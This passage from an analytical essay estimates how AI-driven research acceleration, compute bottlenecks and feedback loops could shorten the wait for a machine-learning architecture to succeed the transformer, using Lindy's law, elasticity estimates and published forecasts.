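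The team also labelled 3.7 million authors by their main field in each year (AI, systems or theory) and counted 918,862 changes of field across all 36 years, not only those since 2017. About 54 per cent of the changes were moves into AI. The other 46 per cent were moves out of AI or between systems and theory. If they were all moves out of AI, its net gain was only about 70,000 moves. The gain was larger if many were between systems and theory.

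Lu and colleagues describe the people who moved into AI as mid-career, and report that the probability of moving peaks at an age of 31.8. But their statistical model counts age from a researcher's first publication, so 31.8 would mean someone in their late fifties.

Peer reviewers' average confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. The team attributes this to the difficulty of finding reviewers with the right expertise. A change in the sample could also have contributed, because most of the conferences supplied reviews only from 2023 onwards.

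Lu and colleagues base their claim about exhaustion on a count of nouns. They count a noun as an "idea" once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two successive years, and stop counting it after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new nouns rose and then fell after both AlexNet and the transformer. The total number in use grew along an S-curve and then dropped below the curve's ceiling. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. They conclude that larger breakthroughs use up the variety that later ones need.

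Counting nouns is a rough way to count ideas. Translation researchers gave the old word "attention" a new meaning in 2014, so the count would miss one of the decade's most important ideas but include the name of a popular product. The team got similar results with phrases instead of single nouns, but phrases have the same weakness.

The fitted curves are also weak evidence. Each has six adjustable numbers, including a rate of decline, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly values. A curve that flexible can fit almost any six points. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a firm conclusion about language models.

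Structural biology went through similar cycles after cryo-electron microscopy, a method for imaging frozen molecules, and after AlphaFold. But the number of different nouns in use grew strongly after AlphaFold, apparently because its predictions of protein structures revived topics that researchers had nearly abandoned. A very large advance can therefore increase the variety of topics in a field.

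Lu and colleagues also warn that conferences may narrow research further by requiring people who submit more papers to review more. In their simulation of 100 scientists, five of whom submitted far more papers than the rest, this rule concentrated the accepted papers around the tastes of those five. They chose the simulation's settings by hand and present it as an illustration, not a prediction.

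All the historical evidence is correlational, and none of it tests whether a narrower field takes longer to produce a successor. Earlier cases support both answers. Neural networks survived the 1990s because a minority kept working on them while most of the field preferred other methods. But the transformer came only five years after AlexNet, and several of the ideas it combined came from the neural network boom that AlexNet had helped start.

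## How much AI could shorten a stall in machine learning

Nobody knows when the next architectural advance will come, but we can calculate how a guess at the date should change with the pace of research. The resulting waiting times are illustrations, not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions nobody has been able to test.

### The Lindy estimate

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten blog, May 2026) applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. If nothing has equalled the transformer since 2017, the wait for a comparable breakthrough has lasted nine years, and the rule predicts about nine more.

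The rule follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall at any point between the last advance and the next. If the next advance comes in exactly t years, 9/(9 + t) of the wait is already over. The wait lasts more than t more years only if the share already over is smaller than that, which also has probability 9/(9 + t).

| Further years | Chance of waiting longer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
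| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 27 | 25% |
| 81 | 10% |

The median wait is nine years, and the chance of an advance within three years is 25 per cent. Alexander argues that people who dismiss AGI as remote because they think it needs a "new paradigm" should accept these odds for an idea as important as the transformer. For an idea as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent within about five years.

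The rule would have been fairly accurate for the LSTM. In 2006, nine years after the LSTM appeared, it would have predicted nine more years, and the transformer took eleven. But one case cannot confirm the rule, and the starting date is debatable. Someone who considers mixture of experts as important as the transformer could count from the Switch Transformer of 2021, which would make the median five years. The rule also leaves out everything people know about the field, including how many more researchers it has now than in 2017.

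### Counting research instead of years

Years are a poor measure of effort in a growing field. One can apply the same rule to research input, the labour and computing power that go into research, by assuming that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the total research between the two advances. Suppose that input grows continuously at 30 per cent a year, which compounds to 35 per cent over twelve months:

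1. Set today's rate of research to 1. In t years, it will be e^(0.3t).
2. The research done in the past nine years is (1 − e^(−2.7)) / 0.3 = 3.1, so it would take only 3.1 years at today's rate.
3. The research done in the next t years will be (e^(0.3t) − 1) / 0.3.
4. The median is the time at which the two amounts are equal, t = ln(2 − e^(−2.7)) / 0.3, or about 2.2 years.

The chance of an advance is then 25 per cent within 0.9 years and 75 per cent within 4.4 years. Most of the difference from Alexander's nine years comes from the second step, because much of the research since 2017 was done recently.

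The growth rate of 30 per cent is only an example. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If research input had tripled every year since 2017 and kept tripling, the median would be less than eight months. But most of those people and chips go into building, selling and running the existing kind of model, so the figures are a poor measure of the effort to find a different one.

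Additional researchers also duplicate one another's work. If doubling their number multiplies output by only the square root of 2 (a 41 per cent increase), input that grows by 30 per cent a year raises output by 15 per cent a year, and the median rises to 3.7 years.

### When ideas get harder to find

If each advance uses up some of the easier ideas, the same research achieves less every year. In the formula above, one can subtract this decline from the growth of input. With input growing at 30 per cent, the median becomes:

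| Yearly fall in research productivity | Net growth | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 20% | 3.0 years |
| 20% | 10% | 4.7 years |
| 30% | 0% | 9 years |

The last row gives Alexander's original estimate. He thinks growing numbers of researchers usually offset the increasing difficulty of research, so the time between advances stays about the same. He considers nine years a useful upper bound because the field of AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to their number.

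The median could exceed nine years, because productivity could fall faster than input grows. If net input shrank by 10 per cent a year, all future research would amount to about two thirds of the research since 2017, and by the same rule the chance that the advance ever came would be 41 per cent. If productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for computer chips, the median would be 2.7 years. Nobody has a comparable figure for new architectures, because there have been too few of them.

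### Time spent waiting for machines

Amdahl's law applies to the wait for a new architecture as well as to a single project. If 40 per cent of each research cycle is machine time and AI makes the remaining labour ten times as fast, nine years of research would take 4.1 years. Even if the labour took no time at all, the machine time would still take 3.6 years. If machine time made up 80 per cent of the cycle, the same speedup in labour would only shorten the nine years to 7.4.

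Combining these assumptions gives intermediate results. If input grows at 30 per cent, productivity falls at 20 per cent, and labour is ten times as fast in a cycle that is 40 per cent machine time, the median is 2.4 years. Without the faster labour, it would be 4.7 years.

Some machine time is hard to avoid because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) puts the training time of a leading model at about three months. If the developers of a new architecture needed ten full-size attempts, each based on the last, training alone would take about two and a half years.

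But companies choose how long to train. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that companies could use more efficient algorithms to shorten training as well as to make models larger. For example, with a 30-fold gain in efficiency, a model that needs ten times as much effective compute could finish training in a third of the time. Very fast progress would also make long training runs less attractive, because a model could be out of date before it was finished.

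### Can more labour replace compute?

The calculation that includes machine time assumes that a given experiment always needs the same compute. Researchers with more time could use less compute by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones earlier. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per worker.

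Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the research effort F that results from compute K and labour L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute. If compute and labour have equal weight and the amount of compute stays the same, more labour has the following effect:

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
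|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | no limit |

The machine-time example corresponds to σ = 0.5 with weights of 40 and 60 per cent. When σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops additional labour from helping, whereas above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58.

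A second version of their model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of the leading models. When those models grow tenfold, a company needs ten times the compute to run as many of these experiments as before. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more labour would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

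The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no regular figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful. An Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 into final training runs, and 90 per cent into experiments. The sources may disagree partly because they define training differently.

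The higher estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, which is just low enough for compute to be a bottleneck. In a later paper with Cunningham, they call these findings inconclusive.

Their model also suggests that learning from smaller experiments could ease the bottleneck. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A constant factor like this does not change the estimate of σ. But if AI systems became steadily better at learning from small experiments, a fixed supply of compute would support a growing number of useful experiments.

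*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines research labour separately. It models research as a range of tasks that all contribute to the result, some of which only people can do. An AI system can speed up research by doing its current tasks with less compute or by taking over tasks that people still do. Using less compute helps little if the bottleneck is a human task, such as choosing which architecture deserves a large training run. The model leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot resolve the dispute over σ.

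### Feedback loops

A better AI system could do better research, which could produce an even better system. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which each AI system writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the systems' efficiency, so the same computers can run two systems.

If each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three need 2, 6 and 18 papers. One, two and then four systems write them in 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. The times for all further doublings then bring the total to 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, when efficiency would be infinite, though real progress would reach a physical limit first.

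The result depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. For example, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last if r is 0.7, and 37 per cent less time if r is 3.

Epoch AI's median estimate of r for computer vision was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise the range to between 1 and 4 for AI software in general, because the original figure omits new capabilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, which includes both a slowdown and an explosion, because past researchers had more computing power every year and the AI systems in their scenario would not.

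Even the lower range may be too optimistic for architectures. Eth and Davidson mention that researchers may have picked the easiest improvements at each new scale of compute, which they could not keep doing if compute stopped growing. The transformer may be an example, because most of its estimated advantage over the LSTM appears only with large amounts of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such a loop is already strong enough to accelerate progress without more people or chips. They estimate its strength by multiplying three numbers:

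- **Returns to research:** Training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1.
- **Effect of efficiency on capability:** Making training 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. In their formula, this corresponds to 6.5.
- **Effect of capability on research:** They have no direct measurement, so they calculate the value needed for the product to exceed 1. The answer is 1 / 6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort for each point on the index.

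They then compare this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. This gain works out to ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point. The loop would therefore have a strength of about 0.56, too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

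A loop below the threshold can still amplify gains from outside. If its strength stayed at 0.56, each outside gain would lead to a further gain 56 per cent of its size, then another of 31 per cent, and so on, eventually totalling 2.3 times the original gain. The factor of four is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. If it were two, the strength would be 0.28 and the total only 1.4 times the original gain. But newer models seem to help more per point than older ones, so the loop could become self-sustaining later.

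### Why faster software need not mean new architectures

AI may speed up the parts of research that are easiest to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help more with making existing models run efficiently than with designing architectures, because testing an architecture is expensive. Progress could then come in spurts. If agents cut half of a training run's cost tenfold, training would become 1.8 times as efficient, but another tenfold cut to the same half would raise that to only 1.98 times. Further progress would then depend on the other half.

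A METR experiment showed such diminishing returns on a popular challenge to make a small language model called NanoGPT train faster. Contributors to the challenge implied that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. An agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run, and a better agent might get further. But the agent in Dublin also ran out of useful small changes to make to a vision transformer.

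Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, makes this objection from a researcher's perspective in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI makes research many times faster within a few years. Lambert argues that this could happen only if research were mostly writing code and making computation efficient. Researchers also study their data, follow hunches and sometimes risk a large training run on a vague idea. Agents use trial and error to raise a narrow score, which improves a model a little, but he thinks this would not have led anyone to train GPT-3 or develop o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

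He also doubts that companies would give much compute to autonomous agents while their own researchers are short of it. Most compute goes to improvements that will probably work in the next model. This makes the machine-time problem worse for architectures, because unusual designs have to compete with safer projects for the same chips.

Lambert expected AI to make research easier without causing an obvious acceleration, but METR now estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. His argument about major new ideas has held up better, because no company has shown that an agent found one. In a later Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but still expects roughly linear progress, because adding more agents and compute also adds repetition and waste.

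### Judging an architecture from small models

A design that is excellent in large models can be worse than the existing one in small models. Suppose a new architecture performs as well as the existing one at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its compute-equivalent gain then grows with compute, C, as C^0.28, the rate estimated for the transformer over the LSTM.

| Compute for the old architecture (FLOP) | Gain from the new one |
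|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.28 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 48 |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the new design needs 3.6 times as much compute as the old one, so an agent that tested it only at that scale would discard it. The break-even point is invented, but Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs and convolutional networks can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a similar warning about treating all progress in algorithms as a single multiplier. Both papers cite the same experiments on speech by Droppo and Elibol, so they are not independent evidence.

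Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing trends instead of single results. In this example, the new design needs 13 times as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, 6.9 times at 10¹⁵, 3.6 times at 10¹⁶ and 1.9 times at 10¹⁷. It is worse at all four scales, but its disadvantage nearly halves with each tenfold increase in compute, so it should break even at about 10¹⁸. In the same way, Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's advantage over the LSTM growing in models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

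The forecast can be useful even if it is imprecise. If the exponent of 0.28 were off by 0.05, extrapolating from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP would put the final gain off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction. The gain could be 21 or 107 instead of 48, but any of these would justify a larger test.

As a further reason for optimism, Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That was easier than predicting how a new architecture will scale, because OpenAI already knew how its existing type of model behaved as it grew. A new architecture may need different settings at each size, and poor settings can change the slope of the scaling trend. Testing four sizes with five learning rates each takes 20 training runs per idea instead of one, though the smaller runs use little compute.

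Some methods may show no advantage in small experiments, which leaves researchers no trend to extrapolate. If a model solves one problem in a million, reinforcement learning on a thousand attempts will usually find no correct answer to reward. The method would look useless in a small experiment, although it works well once a model can solve a few per cent of the problems. An architecture meant to support long reasoning could be misjudged in the same way.

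Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 doesn't increase capability, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. In this case, a research agent with fixed hardware would soon stop making progress.

They also suggest that the historical pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies that expected larger budgets had little reason to develop methods for small ones. If compute stopped growing, people and agents could look for architectures that make better use of the available compute. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that such architectures exist.

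### Would agents propose an unfamiliar idea?

Language models learn from existing work, so they might mostly suggest variations on it. Lambert thinks training them on known tasks could as easily narrow their abilities as give them a scientist's perspective. Cunningham and colleagues cite mixed evidence. In one study, reviewers rated a language model's research ideas highly compared with people's, though a high rating does not mean that an idea works. Another study, of autonomous research attempts, found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution.

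Nearly all the parts of the transformer had already appeared in published papers, so an AI system that had read them could in principle have proposed the combination. AI agents can also draw on several fields at once, so they might have brought backpropagation to neural networks years earlier. They would have had less of an advantage in discovering copper-oxide superconductors, because no paper reported that these compounds were superconductors until somebody cooled and measured one.

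The number of proposals matters less than how different they are. Suppose that one idea in 10,000 would lead to an architectural advance. Among 10,000 independent ideas, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the agents repeat the same 100 ideas, the chance is about 1 per cent, however many copies run. Agents built on the same few models may well propose similar ideas, and people already concentrate on similar topics.

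Ideas may not be the scarcest resource. Alexander thinks the leading companies already have proposals for new paradigms and avoid them because scaling the current one still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the alternatives. This assumes at least one alternative is good enough, which is doubtful because many modifications have failed in independent tests. But if he is right that companies already have plenty of ideas, agents would help most by testing them well, which depends on compute.

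### Would a lull be surprising?

By one account, Yudkowsky would find a lull in overall AI progress much less surprising than Christiano would, because Yudkowsky thinks AGI requires insights that arrive unpredictably. He once said his rough feeling was that progress was faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020. But the later period produced GPT-3, so his impression shows how hard it is to recognise a lull while it is happening.

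Christiano expects smoother progress, but thinks a lull is easier to produce than a spurt because progress slows when investment grows more slowly, while a spurt needs investment to grow even faster from an already high level. Yudkowsky expects AGI earlier, which also affects the comparison because it leaves less time for a lull beforehand.

Their views are easier to reconcile if they are about different measures of progress. Major new architectures have been rare and irregular, as Yudkowsky would expect, while general capability has risen fairly steadily through larger models and many smaller improvements. A stall in architecture would cause a lull in general capability only if these other sources of progress also weakened.

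Research input could stop growing if compute became harder to expand. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If research input stopped growing today, the median wait in the 30 per cent example would rise from 2.2 to 3.1 years. The increase is modest because the field would keep its present size. If research fell to half of today's rate, the median would be 6.2 years.

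Published forecasts are mostly about the speed of AI research in general, not new architectures. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028, but that successor could still be a transformer. Alexander's estimate of a 25 per cent chance within three years is more directly about the next architecture, but it is based on little more than the date of the last one.
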